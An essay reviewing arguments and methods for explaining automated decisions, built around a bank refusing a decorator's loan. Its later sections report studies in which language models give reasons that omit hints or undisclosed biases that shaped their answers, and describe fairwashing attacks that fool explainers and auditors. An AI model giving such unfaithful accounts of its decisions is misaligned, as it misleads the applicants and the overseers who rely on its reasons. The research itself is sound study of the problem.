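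The word "reason" is used both in explaining an action and in justifying it. A motivating reason is a consideration that someone acted on, whether or not it was true or good. A normative reason is a fact that actually counts in favour of the action. People who eat spinach for its iron have a motivating reason, but Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) point out in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that spinach is not a good source of iron. The clerk needs to know the system's motivating reasons so that he can judge whether they are also normative. Kolářová and Schmude (2025) complain in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* that current methods mostly give affected people descriptions of how a system works, and want them to receive justifications.

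### The argument from responsibility

Baum and colleagues use a hiring case. Herbert, a personnel manager, rejects April, a Black woman, because an accredited program recommends it. Herbert has no way of knowing that the program is biased against Black women. The argument has five steps:

1. When a decision made with the help of AI wrongs someone, there should be a person whom others can rightly blame for it.
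2. Often this can only be someone who sees the recommendation and makes the final decision.
3. People are directly responsible for a decision only if they were in a position to know what they were doing, in the respects that matter morally.
4. A recommendation without an explanation often leaves the decider unable to know this.
5. The system should therefore explain its recommendations, preferably by giving reasons.

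One argument for the first step is that people are more careful when they could be blamed. Another argument is about justice. If April had lost the job because of a natural disaster, she could not justly blame anyone, but people built and used this program, so it seems that someone should have to answer to her.

Shifting the blame from Herbert to whoever built or bought the program is difficult, because so many people contribute to such a system that it is hard to say which of them did wrong. Perhaps none did, since even the least biased program that anyone could have built might treat a few applicants unfairly. Baum and colleagues accept that some decisions may have nobody to answer for them. They allow this if little is at stake, as with film recommendations, or if a person would have no time to take over, as in some self-driving cars, but neither exception covers a refused business loan.

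The third step rests on a common view of responsibility. If someone turns on a light and a freak fault electrocutes the neighbour, they are responsible for turning on the light but not for the electrocution. Similarly, Herbert knows that he is rejecting April but not that he is discriminating against her.

His position is worse if he disagrees with the program. Suppose he had put April among his top three candidates and the program leaves her out. It may be biased, or it may have excluded her because people with her qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Herbert can't tell which, so whatever he does is arbitrary. Even if such disagreements are rare, the company has no reason to buy the program if Herbert can use its recommendation only when it matches his own judgment.

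Herbert could side with whoever has the better track record, himself or the program. Baum and colleagues concede this where such a record exists, but think there often isn't one. In lending, the record is always incomplete, because the bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. A clerk who defers to a program with a good record isn't choosing arbitrarily, but he still doesn't know whether he is refusing the decorator because of where she lives.

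### Reasons that the decider can weigh

To resolve a disagreement, the clerk has to find out whether the system used different facts or drew a different conclusion from the same ones. The system may have three late payments on file when the decorator's statements show one. Or it may count uneven income as a sign of trouble, while the clerk knows that decorators earn little in January and a lot in May. One fact can also change the weight of another. If the bank's own payment system failed in the week of the decorator's late payment, that payment no longer counts against her. Baum and colleagues call a fact like the bank's failure a disabler. They want an explanation to give the most relevant reasons, the direction and strength of each, and any facts that strengthen, weaken or disable them.

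This is why they prefer reasons to counterfactual explanations. In a variation on their example, April got into Yale because her mother bribed the university. If Herbert learns only that the program would have recommended her without the bribe, he can't tell whether it holds the bribe against her or just disregards the degree. The clerk has the same difficulty with the counterfactual about three years of accounts. He can't tell whether a short record counts against the decorator in itself or only makes the system discount her good income.

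When Baum and colleagues say that a scoring model has reasons, they mean only that certain information helped to determine its output, without supposing that the system is aware of anything. Schmidt, Baum and colleagues defend this usage against four objections in *The Reasons of AI Systems*, starting from the premise that people use AI systems because they work so well.

Finding the reasons is harder. A neural network, a model made of many simple connected units, may contain no separate reasons, or none that people could understand. Baum and colleagues suggest building a simpler model that gives roughly the same answers for similar cases, and taking the reasons from that. But these may not be the reasons that produced the original output. If the clerk's panel lists uneven income when the output actually depended on the postcode, he will weigh the wrong reasons in good faith. He will be no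 more responsible for the discrimination than if the panel had been blank, but he will look responsible, which is worse. The argument therefore supports only explanations that are reasonably faithful to how the system produced its output.

Even a faithful explanation would not be enough if the bank reprimanded the clerk for every override. Knowledge is only one of the four conditions for an effective overseer in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024). The others are power over the outcome, self-control and fitting intentions.

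### The argument from self-advocacy

Vredenburgh bases her case for explanation on the interests of the people affected. On her account, people have a right to something if it protects an important and widespread interest from a standing threat, does so better than the alternatives, and imposes a burden that everyone can tolerate. The interest here is what she calls informed self-advocacy. People who live under rules made by others need to be able to represent their interests to the rule-makers, adapt their conduct to the rules, and have mistakes and unfair treatment corrected.

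Josef K., in Kafka's novel *The Trial*, can do none of this because he never learns the charge against him or the rules of the court. Vredenburgh sees a similar problem in Washington, D.C., where the school system used a complex proprietary model in deciding which teachers to dismiss, and the teachers could not find anyone to explain the results. The interest matters most where institutions hold power over people who cannot avoid them. This applies to banks to some degree, because a decorator who needs a van and has no savings can't easily do without a lender.

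Different explanations serve different parts of this interest. To plan ahead, the decorator needs general causal information, such as what tends to make self-employed people repay and which of those factors the bank counts. If she wants to dispute a rule or how the bank applied it to her, she needs to know the rule and the main reasons for it.

Evidence that something went wrong is often not enough. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for a series of low-skilled jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest score, on a personality test. His father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Most people would not know what to make of such a score, so Vredenburgh wants them to have free expert help as well as explanations, much as welfare claimants have caseworkers.

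To keep the burden tolerable, she asks decision-makers to outline their rules rather than give a detailed history of every decision. An Australian case shows how useful an outline can be. The government looked for overpaid welfare benefits with an algorithm that spread each person's annual income evenly over the year. Many claimants had seasonal or insecure work and had earned little or nothing in the weeks when they claimed, so they received debt notices by mistake. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could correct the mistakes without a detailed account of their own cases. The decorator, whose income is also uneven, could use the same kind of information.

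This right is weaker than the one the Court of Justice recognised in C-203/22 because it does not cover what the controller actually did with a particular person's data, but it is stronger in that it includes the reasons for the rule.

Cordasco and Véliz argued in 2026 that self-advocacy alone cannot support a general right to explanation. To serve self-advocacy, an explanation must be true, and people must be able to check it. Cordasco and Véliz argue that requiring such explanations makes decisions worse when deciders have to discover what matters as they go along. They accept that legality, fairness or trust may still call for an explanation. Their criticism seems to apply better to Herbert than to the bank. Nobody can list in advance everything that makes a good manager, whereas the bank knew beforehand that it wanted borrowers who repay and how much risk it would accept. But the model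 still had to learn which facts predict repayment, so requiring a full explanation of each score might reduce accuracy somewhat.

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, go further and argue that in most cases such a right is superfluous, impossible to satisfy or not the best way to secure what matters. They add that the cases in which only an explanation would expose a bad decision are too rare and scattered to support a right. Their argument is strong if the bank recorded the decorator's income wrongly, since a copy of her data would reveal the error. But the copy wouldn't help her find the fault if the bank had the right figures and averaged them badly. Such faults are not necessarily scattered either, because a program repeats them for everyone in the same position, as the Australian debt notices show. An auditor may well catch a repeated fault without any applicant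 receiving an explanation, but that would come fourteen months too late for the decorator.

Her claim to an explanation may also have a basis that does not depend on how she uses it. Grant, Behrends and Basl (*What we owe to decision-subjects*, 2023) argue that decision-makers owe people proper consideration, and that using an automated system sometimes violates this duty. If the clerk cannot find out whether the score took account of the decorator's full order book, he may have violated this duty even if she never asks why he refused.

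### When each argument applies

The argument from responsibility mainly supports explanation at run time. Learning fourteen months later that the score depended on the applicant's district does not make the clerk responsible for having ignored that. Inspection still matters to the argument, because the decorator cannot blame the right person until someone finds out what happened, and the clerk cannot defend himself unless he can show what was on his screen.

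The argument from self-advocacy supports explanation both at run time and after the fact. The decorator needs to know what she could change while the bank is still willing to reconsider. Mistakes and unfair patterns are often discovered only afterwards, when she or an expert acting for her needs the reasons to get the decision corrected. Part of the argument applies even before run time, since people who want a say in the bank's rules need to hear the reasons for them before the bank adopts them.

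### Human deciders are opaque too

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, suspect that critics hold machines to a standard people do not meet. They quote a researcher who says that human credit checkers rely heavily on the first few seconds and on how much they like the applicant, so a well-dressed young person does better than an unshaven one. People are also often wrong about their own motives and make up reasons afterwards. Zerilli and colleagues conclude that explanations of automated decisions should resemble the ones people give each other, which name the few considerations that decided the matter and leave out the internal workings.

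Hill rejects the double standard argument in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*. In Hill's version, the argument is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human deciders, so the concern that it should be more transparent is mistaken. This is rather stronger than the position of Zerilli and colleagues, who favour a right to explanation and question only its form. Like Baum and colleagues, they want explanations that give reasons. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend the double standard and describe two kinds of situation in which algorithms should meet a higher standard than humans.

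In the loan case, Zerilli and colleagues are right about the clerk and the applicant, who could do little with a list of the model's internal numbers, but wrong about the auditor. As an example of a demand for internal workings, they cite draft EU guidance that recommends a complex mathematical explanation where experts need one to verify a decision process, and the auditor is such an expert. The model can also affect more people than a prejudiced clerk, since it may score applicants at every branch while he harms only those at his own counter. If clerks really are so opaque, the bank should probably expect more of them too.

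### Accuracy before explanation

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors have long used treatments without knowing why they work, and that choosing a less accurate system because it is easier to explain can harm patients through missed diagnoses and unnecessary tests. On this view, people should judge a system by how well it performs when they test it.

Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, replies that an accurate system does not guarantee accurate decisions, because people decide how to use its output. In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, participants had to spot deceptive hotel reviews. The AI was right 86 per cent of the time. Participants were right in 55.5 per cent of cases without it and 53.9 per cent with it, because they usually kept their own answer when the AI disagreed. People can also trust a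 system too much. Dell'Acqua gave 181 recruiters AI help in assessing job candidates. Recruiters with an 85 per cent accurate system did worse than those with a 75 per cent accurate one, apparently because they made less effort.

These results show that accuracy is not enough, but they do not show that explanations would help. Buijsman acknowledges that the common explanation methods have improved decisions little or not at all, and suggests that this is because they did not give people any real understanding. Explanations designed to make checking easy had better results in a few studies. The argument that explanation leads to better outcomes therefore depends largely, so far, on explanations that most systems do not yet provide. Buijsman also concedes that this argument gives no reason to reject an opaque system if it still leads to better results.

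The comparison with medicine does not hold for loans, because a patient and a doctor want the same thing, while a borrower and a bank may not. If the decorator's score is accurate, about 91 of every 100 applicants with that score would repay, but the bank would refuse all 100 because of its 6 per cent limit. That limit is a decision about how much risk to accept. No test of accuracy can show that it is the right limit, so the bank would still have to justify it.

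Buijsman proposes using opaque systems where nobody needs their reasons. At one health insurer, a system pays the clear claims and passes the rest to employees, who judge them without its help. A bank could approve loans the same way, so every refusal would come from a clerk who could explain it. But the clerk might rely on the kind of first impressions that Zerilli and colleagues describe, so the bank would have to check the clerk's judgements too.

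### Explaining an unjust rule

Giving reasons can also make a decision look more legitimate than it is. Suppose the bank truthfully tells the decorator that borrowers in her district default more often. She may accept this as a justification, even if they default more often because banks there have only ever lent on harsh terms. Vredenburgh acknowledges the related danger that a simplified account can give people the illusion of understanding.

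Giving people reasons also does not improve their values. In the Yale example, Herbert counts the bribe in April's favour because it shows that she comes from a rich and well-connected family. If he were given the program's reasons, he could still hire her on that basis, though he would then be responsible for doing so.

The reply is that people can't challenge a rule they don't know. Vredenburgh would require the bank to state its reasons for using postcodes, which the decorator or her adviser could then dispute. This may work if the bank is embarrassed by its reasons or a court can forbid them, but it is less likely to work if the bank can truthfully and lawfully say that postcodes predict default. The objection therefore succeeds against a causal explanation on its own, but is weaker where the bank must also justify the rule to someone who can change it. Vredenburgh adds that reducing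 a decision's importance is sometimes better than explaining it. For example, a second lender with different criteria might help the decorator more than a clearer letter from the first.

### Replacing the black box

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and instead use models simple enough to read. An explanation that matched the black box in every case could replace it, and any other explanation is sometimes wrong. Tech Policy Press' *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decisionmaking in Europe's GDPR and AI* argues that people cannot safely rely on approximate explanations to overturn unfair decisions, so a legal right to explanation is feasible only with readable models.

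Buijsman reports that studies have found no clear trade-off between readability and accuracy, contrary to the usual objection that readable models are less accurate. Vredenburgh still thinks the losses from banning complex models everywhere would be too great, partly because accurate predictions can help distribute benefits fairly. For high-stakes decisions that impose harms or concern something people are entitled to, she would rule out opaque systems that leave people unable to understand how to comply with the rules. She would allow rougher explanations for high-stakes decisions that distribute benefits.

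Credit could fall on either side of that line, though Vredenburgh notes that American law treats it as an entitlement. Either way, Rudin's proposal suits the decorator's loan well. A credit model can work with a manageable number of named quantities, such as income, debts and years in business, and if the model is readable, both the clerk and the auditor could see what the postcode contributed. It seems reasonable to expect the bank to show that a black box predicts clearly better before using one. If it predicts better, the bank has a harder choice, because the readable model would turn away more people who would have repaid, or lend to more who would not.

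## How an explanation is produced while the system runs

Whichever kind of model the bank chooses, it needs software that turns the model's workings into a sentence the clerk can read while the decorator is still at the counter. *Towards Self-Explainable Cyber-Physical Systems* (Blumreiter, Greenyer and colleagues, 2019) proposed a general design for such software. The design adapts a loop that IBM described for self-adjusting systems, which monitor events, analyse them, plan a change and carry it out. The new loop replaces the last two steps with building an explanation and conveying it. Engineers can add this loop to any kind of system.

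### The explanation loop

The example is a stretch of road that roadworks have narrowed. Approaching cars register with a controller, which tells each one to pass or stop. One driver has to stop although the roadworks are on the other side and the road ahead looks clear. The loop explains this in four steps:

1. Monitor: the software records which lane the car is in and what the controller replied. A fuller version would also record the car's speed and the driver's questions.
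2. Analyse: it checks whether anyone needs an explanation, either because the driver has asked or because the system has done something unexpected. Here, stopping a car in the apparently free lane is enough.
3. Build: it consults an explanation model, which represents what makes the system react as it does, and finds two causes. A car is already coming through from the other end, and an emergency vehicle has registered there too.
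4. Explain: it consults a recipient model, which describes what the recipient knows and prefers, and puts the causes into a sentence on the driver's display. An engineer might get a log file instead.

Building the explanation is usually the hardest step. One kind of explanation model is a tree with "vehicle stops" at the root and possible reasons on the branches, each with a condition to check and a sentence to display. Someone has to write the tree by hand, so it covers only the situations that person thought of. Another kind is the controller's own rules in executable form, each with a note attached. If the driver asks why there is a priority vehicle, the software can go back to when the emergency vehicle registered. It could also run the rules forward to work out when the car may go.

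Neither kind can explain behaviour that is missing from the model, such as an emergency manoeuvre in freak weather. Engineers can add the behaviour afterwards, but that doesn't help the driver at the time. Blumreiter and colleagues only sketched their design, though they cite earlier work in which a tree of this kind helped operators understand what underwater vehicles were doing.

Monitoring is easy in the bank because the software only has to record the application, the score and the version of the model. The analysis can be equally simple, with an explanation needed whenever the clerk asks for one or the risk exceeds 6 per cent. But nobody wrote the scoring model's rules, so there is no explanation model to consult. The bank has four main ways to obtain one or do without.

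| Method | What it needs | What it returns | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable model | The model itself | The rule or sum that produced the result | Almost none |
| Feature attribution | The case, many runs of the model and something to compare the case with | A number for each fact about the applicant | Short for some types of model, impractical for others unless the software approximates |
| Counterfactual explanation | The case, many runs of the model, a measure of distance and a list of what may change | A similar case with a different result | That of a search, which usually stops before it has tried everything |
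| Stated reasons | A language model that made the decision | A text | That of generating a longer answer |

### Models short enough to read

Bringas Colmenarejo, State and Comandé (2025), in *How should an explanation be?*, list the few types of model that researchers generally accept as readable: linear models, decision trees, rule lists and decision sets. A rule list for small business loans might look like this:

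1. If the applicant has missed three or more payments in two years, refuse.
2. Otherwise, if the business has less than two years of accounts and the loan exceeds four months' income, refuse.
3. Otherwise, approve.

If the system refuses the decorator under rule 2, the explanation is rule 2 with her figures filled in. This explanation is faithful because that rule produced the result.

This stops working when the list gets long. To fully understand the decision, an applicant refused under rule 40 has to know that the 39 earlier rules did not apply. A model may also be readable only to specialists. Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer (2023) point out in *Get Your Act Together* that the weights of a linear model probably mean nothing to a layperson, so the software still has to convey them in another form.

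The bank could also keep its black box and take the reasons from a simpler model, as Baum and colleagues suggested. For example, it could fit a rule list to the black box's outputs. The list is then a surrogate, and its fidelity is the share of cases in which it gives the same result as the black box. If 5 per cent of applicants are self-employed, a surrogate with 95 per cent fidelity could differ from the black box on every one of them. Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues therefore want developers to check whether fidelity differs between groups.

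### Dividing a score among its causes

Feature attribution gives each fact about the applicant a share of the result. Suppose the decorator tries a second lender, which scores applicants in points and lends to anyone with at least 500. It uses only two facts, monthly income and the number of missed payments in the last two years, in this invented formula:

score = 500 + 60x − 35m − 20mx

Here x is monthly income above €2,000, in thousands of euros, and m is the number of missed payments. The decorator earns €3,000 a month and has missed two payments, so she scores 450. The lender compares her with a reference applicant who earns €2,000, has missed no payments and scores 500. An applicant with the decorator's income and no missed payments would score 560, and one with the reference income and two missed payments would score 430.

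Her income therefore adds 60 points if it comes first (500 to 560) but only 20 if the missed payments have already come in (430 to 450). The mathematician Lloyd Shapley solved this kind of problem in 1953, when he was looking for a way to divide the gains of a group among its members. His solution is to average over every possible order:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

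The sum runs over every set S of features that does not contain feature i, and n is the number of features. v(S) is the score when the features in S have the applicant's values and the others have the reference values. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features there are two orders, so each counts for half:

- Income: (60 + 20) / 2 = +40
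- Arrears: (−70 − 110) / 2 = −90
- Total: 40 − 90 = −50, the difference between 450 and 500

The shares always add up to the whole difference, so the clerk can see that nothing is missing. The drawback is that the calculation takes much longer as features are added, since two features require four scores and 20 require more than a million. The usual software, SHAP, therefore comes in several versions. According to *XALIGN* (2026), KernelSHAP estimates the shares from a sample, while TreeSHAP uses the structure of models built from decision trees.

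Another method, LIME, makes many small changes to the applicant's data, records how the score changes and fits a simple linear model to the results. Unlike Shapley values, LIME's numbers do not add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the baseline. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) recommends LIME when Shapley values take too much computing, while *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes LIME as needing more computing than TreeSHAP. Both can be right, because TreeSHAP's shortcut works only for tree models.

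Even an exact Shapley calculation depends on the reference. If the lender compares the decorator with an applicant who earns €4,000, has missed no payments and scores 620 points, the same formula gives −130 for arrears and −40 for income, instead of the earlier +40 for income. Both explanations are correct, because the first explains why she scored less than a lower earner with a clean record, and the second why she scored less than a higher earner with one. The clerk can learn very little from a panel that shows "+40" without naming the reference.

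### Why attributions disagree

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, applied four explainers to one model's prediction of one person's income. SHAP gave a large share to the first of the 12 features, while an explainer based on counterfactuals ranked the ninth highest. Krishna and colleagues, cited in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), also found disagreement when they compared six methods on four benchmarks. People treat these methods as interchangeable, but the median correlation between their feature rankings was below 0.5, where 1 would mean the same order. On a public set of German loan records, *XALIGN* found coherent patterns for the length and size of the loan, but the methods did not always agree on whether a given value counted for or against the applicant.

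*Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that much of this disagreement arises because the methods often calculate different quantities, as with the two references for the decorator, and not because the methods are faulty. It proposes checking that two methods explain the same output, with the same features and the same kind of comparison, before concluding that one is unreliable. This is good advice for the software company, but the clerk can't follow it because the clerk sees only one panel with one set of numbers.

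Explanations can also differ because the models differ. Bordt and colleagues trained a linear model and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on the same diabetes data. The two models made the same prediction in 94 per cent of cases, but SHAP explained their shared prediction for one patient differently for each model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) systematically compared models that make the same predictions and traced the difference in their explanations to the type of model. If the bank replaces its scoring model with an equally good one of another type, most applicants may get the same decision but for different reasons.

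Some instability comes from the explainer. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) replaced people's exact ages with age bands and compared the explanations before and after. The change disturbed LIME's ranking of features less than rerunning LIME did, but LIME's results varied between runs 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP's, so random variation may have hidden a real effect. When the bands changed a prediction a lot, the share SHAP gave to age tended to change too, but this link was very weak for LIME. A provider can make LIME repeatable by using the same random seed each time, but the clerk then sees the same arbitrary result on every run.

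### The smallest change that would alter the result

To find a counterfactual explanation, software solves an optimisation problem:

minimise d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) ≥ 500

Here x stands for the applicant's data, x′ for the altered data, f for the scoring formula and d for a measure of the distance between x and x′. The developer also has to decide which facts may change, since applicants can't change some of them, such as their age.

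At the second lender, the decorator would score 505 with one missed payment instead of two, which is enough. With two missed payments, she would need to earn €5,500 a month, €2,500 more than she does now, because each extra €1,000 adds only 20 points. Which change is smaller depends on the distance measure d, and the right measure can't be determined from her data. If €1,000 a month counts as much as one missed payment, the distances are 1 for the payment and 2.5 for the income, so the software reports the payment change. If €3,000 counts as much as one missed payment, the income distance falls to 0.83, so the software reports the income change instead.

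The result may not be useful advice either. She can't undo a missed payment, though she can wait until it is more than two years old. The panel could also confuse the clerk if it shows income as +40 and then shows that more income would get her the loan. Both can be true because the attribution compares her with the reference applicant, while the counterfactual compares her with a version of herself who would get the loan.

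Real models have too many features for software to try every combination. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, describe how one common tool, DiCE, searches in its random mode. It replaces one of the applicant's values with the value of someone in the training data, then replaces two, and so on until the result changes. It stops at the first success, so a different series of random numbers can produce a different explanation. Bordt and colleagues counted more than 100 counterfactuals for each person in the German loan data, which has 20 features. Another technique, better suited to detecting discrimination, is to look for a real person who resembles the applicant but was treated differently.

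### When a language model states its own reasons

The bank could instead give the whole application to a language model, a program that has learnt from large amounts of text how to produce more, and ask it for a decision with reasons. The model could use material that doesn't fit in a table, such as a business plan, and its answer would read like a memo from a colleague. But it generates the reasons the same way as any other text, and nothing guarantees that they match what determined the decision.

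*Walk the Talk?* (2025) defines an explanation's faithfulness as the match between how much each concept in a question affected the answer and how much the explanation implies it did. Researchers can't observe the actual effects directly, so they rely on indirect tests. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that these tests rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions.

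One way to test whether a model's explanation is faithful is to add a hint to a multiple-choice question that points to one of the answers. If the hint changes the model's choice, a faithful explanation should mention it. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Young tested 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint in 41,832 runs. These models acknowledged the hints at rates from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

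These figures are for the reasoning a model writes before it answers. A rougher keyword count found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. Young takes this to mean that models recognise the influence and suppress it, though a short answer also leaves more out. Either way, a clerk who sees only the final answer would miss most of the acknowledgements. The exact rates are also uncertain, because three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

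The experiment closest to the bank's situation is in *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026), which had seven models act as loan officers on 2,500 synthetic applications. Another language model suggested facts that might influence the decisions. For each one, the software wrote two versions of every application, meant to differ only in that fact. The researchers counted a fact as an unstated influence if it had a statistically significant effect and the models' reasons cited it in no more than 30 per cent of the cases where the decision flipped.

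Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often, but cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the cases where its decision flipped. In one pair of applications, it described the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one version and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the other. A clerk reading only one of these explanations would have found nothing wrong, because the debt ratio was real and relevant. Five of the seven models favoured women by 1.5 to 2.8 points without disclosing it, and Gemma 3 27B favoured applicants with good English by 4.8 points. The rewritten applications may have differed in other ways, and the method can find only influences that someone or something has suggested. When the researchers planted secret biases in a model, the method detected 85 per cent of them.

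Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reached a more favourable result with a different test. If an explanation is faithful, it should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They took 7,000 pairs of similar cases, mostly from real datasets on subjects such as heart disease and income. Other language models then predicted how the first model would decide the second case in each pair, with and without its explanation of the first. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

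gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions are right 70 per cent of the time without the explanation and 79 per cent with it, the gain is 9 of a possible 30 points, or 30 per cent. Across 18 models, the gain ranged from 11 to 37 per cent. It was 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher with a model's own explanations than with those written by other models that had given the same answer. A model's own explanations therefore seem to contain some information that an outsider could not work out from its inputs and outputs.

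But between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations misled every predictor. In one case about a car that could not avoid killing someone, GPT-5.2 chose to drive straight on into four men instead of swerving into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men.

The two studies are compatible. An explanation that gives the main financial reasons correctly but leaves out religion would do well in the test by Mayne and colleagues, because religion rarely changes the decision. It would still mislead any applicant whose decision religion did change.

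Some stated reasons are easier to check. If the stated reason for refusing a loan is a missing document, the clerk can look for it. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested such reasons in small models answering quiz questions. When a model's stated reason for rejecting an option was that the option's profile lacked some fact, Rastogi added the fact and asked again. In one of three sets of runs, this changed the choice significantly more often than adding an irrelevant sentence to the same profile did, but the other two sets did not confirm the result. About 32 per cent of the specific complaints were false because the fact was already in the profile.

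A larger model may not solve the problem. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models what change to the input would alter their own answers. The share of suggestions that worked was 12 percentage points higher with each doubling in model size. But Mayne and colleagues found no clear trend with size among proprietary models, and in Young's results a model's family and training mattered more than its size. The way people ask also matters. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) found that models' reports about their own state changed with the wording even when the state did not. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) found that a model can give different answers and explanations when asked the same question again.

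Young mentions that problems with a clear structure can avoid this by having the language model translate the problem into code that calculates the answer. A bank could similarly use a language model only to extract figures from documents and have a readable model calculate the score. The explanation would then be faithful to how the score was calculated from the figures, and the clerk could check the figures against the documents.

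### Who chooses the explanation

Suppose one of the decorator's two missed payments is in dispute. The second lender would rather not draw attention to it, so it tells her she would have got the loan with €2,500 more a month. That is true, but she would probably never learn that removing the disputed payment would also have been enough.

In 2022, Bordt and colleagues built a general argument on situations like this. They called a context cooperative when both the giver and the recipient of an explanation want it to be accurate, as when they are looking for errors in a model. A refused loan is an adversarial context, because the applicant may use the explanation against the bank. The bank can choose the explainer, its settings, the reference data and the exact shape of the model. Bordt and colleagues argued that a complicated model has no single true reason that anyone could check the explanation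 against. They concluded that explanations added to a black box afterwards cannot achieve the law's aims in such disputes, and that anyone unwilling to give the bank this discretion should insist on a readable model. The AI Act was then still a draft, and the Court of Justice had not yet required an account of the procedure the bank had actually applied.

Some later evidence supports them. Researchers use "fairwashing" to mean giving explanations that make an unfair model look fair. According to the survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), later work proved that fairwashing remains possible even when everyone can see the model's predictions, if the auditor relies on explanations instead of inspecting the model. LIME and SHAP test a model with artificial cases, many of which look unlike any real person, and an attack by Slack and colleagues exploited this.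 A dishonest bank could program its system to recognise such cases and treat them fairly while discriminating against real applicants.

Hinns and colleagues examined selective explanation without any such trick. In their example, Bob refuses Alice a loan and tells her she would have got it with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. He has said he prefers explanations with the fewest changes, but he does not tell her she would also have got the loan if she were a man. The researchers define an explanation as cherry-picked if the same procedure could have produced another that ranks higher by the provider's own criterion.

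The provider can also choose the criterion afterwards. In another of their examples, a woman of 30 with a temporary job earns €25,000. One counterfactual changes her income to €28,000 and her gender to male, while another changes her income to €26,000, her job to a permanent one and her age to 31. The first is better if the criterion is the number of changes, but the second is better by a standard measure of distance, with a distance of 1.025 compared with 1.044. A lender that wants to hide the role of gender can say that it uses the distance.

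An auditor would have trouble noticing such manipulation. Hinns and colleagues simulated a provider that claimed only to minimise the number of changes but secretly avoided explanations involving sex or family status. None of the first ten cases revealed the manipulation, and only eight of the first 100 did. They also compared restricted and unrestricted searches in 100 pairs of runs. In 25 pairs, the search that avoided sensitive facts produced explanations with fewer changes on average, because chance had a larger effect than the manipulation. Applicants who can only pool the explanations they have received, without access to the model or the method, would find it practically impossible to detect manipulation. Hinns and colleagues therefore recommend standard procedures and reproducible explanations over attempts to catch manipulation afterwards.

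Other results are more encouraging. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) repeated the attack by Slack and colleagues and tested measures of explanation quality. One measure, AXE, always scored the correct explanations above the manipulated ones. And once the reference applicant and the method are fixed, there is a correct answer to how much the decorator's income contributed, as the calculation for the second lender shows.

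Bordt and colleagues thus seem right about a bank that can choose its method after seeing the results, but too pessimistic about one that cannot. A supervisory authority could require lenders to register their explainer, its settings, the reference data and the distance measure before use, and to report all counterfactuals that tie for closest. The bank could still influence the explanations somewhat through its choice of model, so registration would work best for models that the authority can examine directly.

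### What law and engineering mean by transparency

Registration goes beyond what most engineers would call transparency. Gyevnar and colleagues observe that technical research treats transparency as a property of an algorithm whose path from input to output people can follow. European law treats it as a quality of the whole arrangement between the system, its makers, its users and the people it affects, and values it as a means to other ends, such as accountability. They worked from the 2021 draft of the AI Act, so some of their article numbers are out of date, but the contrast still holds.

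A bank that uses a readable list of rules is transparent in the engineer's sense, but not in the lawyer's if the list stays on the software company's server and applicants receive only a refusal. Some things that count as transparency in law, such as instructions for the deployer, require no explainer.

Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues compare the two sides in more detail. They draw on technical research for five qualities of an explanation that developers can measure: low complexity, fidelity to the model, accuracy on new cases, similar explanations for similar people, and equal fidelity across groups. They draw on European law for five others that require judgment: an explanation should contain what the applicable law demands, serve that law's purpose, be truthful, be intelligible and be easy to obtain. Truthfulness depends on nearly all the technical qualities, and intelligibility corresponds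 to low complexity. Whether the decorator can obtain the explanation depends more on the bank's website and letters than on its algorithm.

They conclude that the bank should first establish what information it legally owes and why, then select a method that can supply it, measure the result, and check it against the law again. A developer who starts with SHAP because it is available may produce an excellent list of contributions for an applicant who was entitled to know something else, such as whether the lender used the disputed payment.

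The difference also affects what authorities have to assess. Gyevnar and colleagues argue that authorities should assess an explainer together with the system it explains, even if another company supplies the explainer, because the two have to work together and a wrong explanation may do more harm than none. If the software company replaces LIME with TreeSHAP and leaves the credit model alone, every applicant gets the same score as before, but the clerk may see different reasons. Gyevnar and colleagues warn that if such an update required recertifying the whole system, providers might prefer to keep an outdated explainer.

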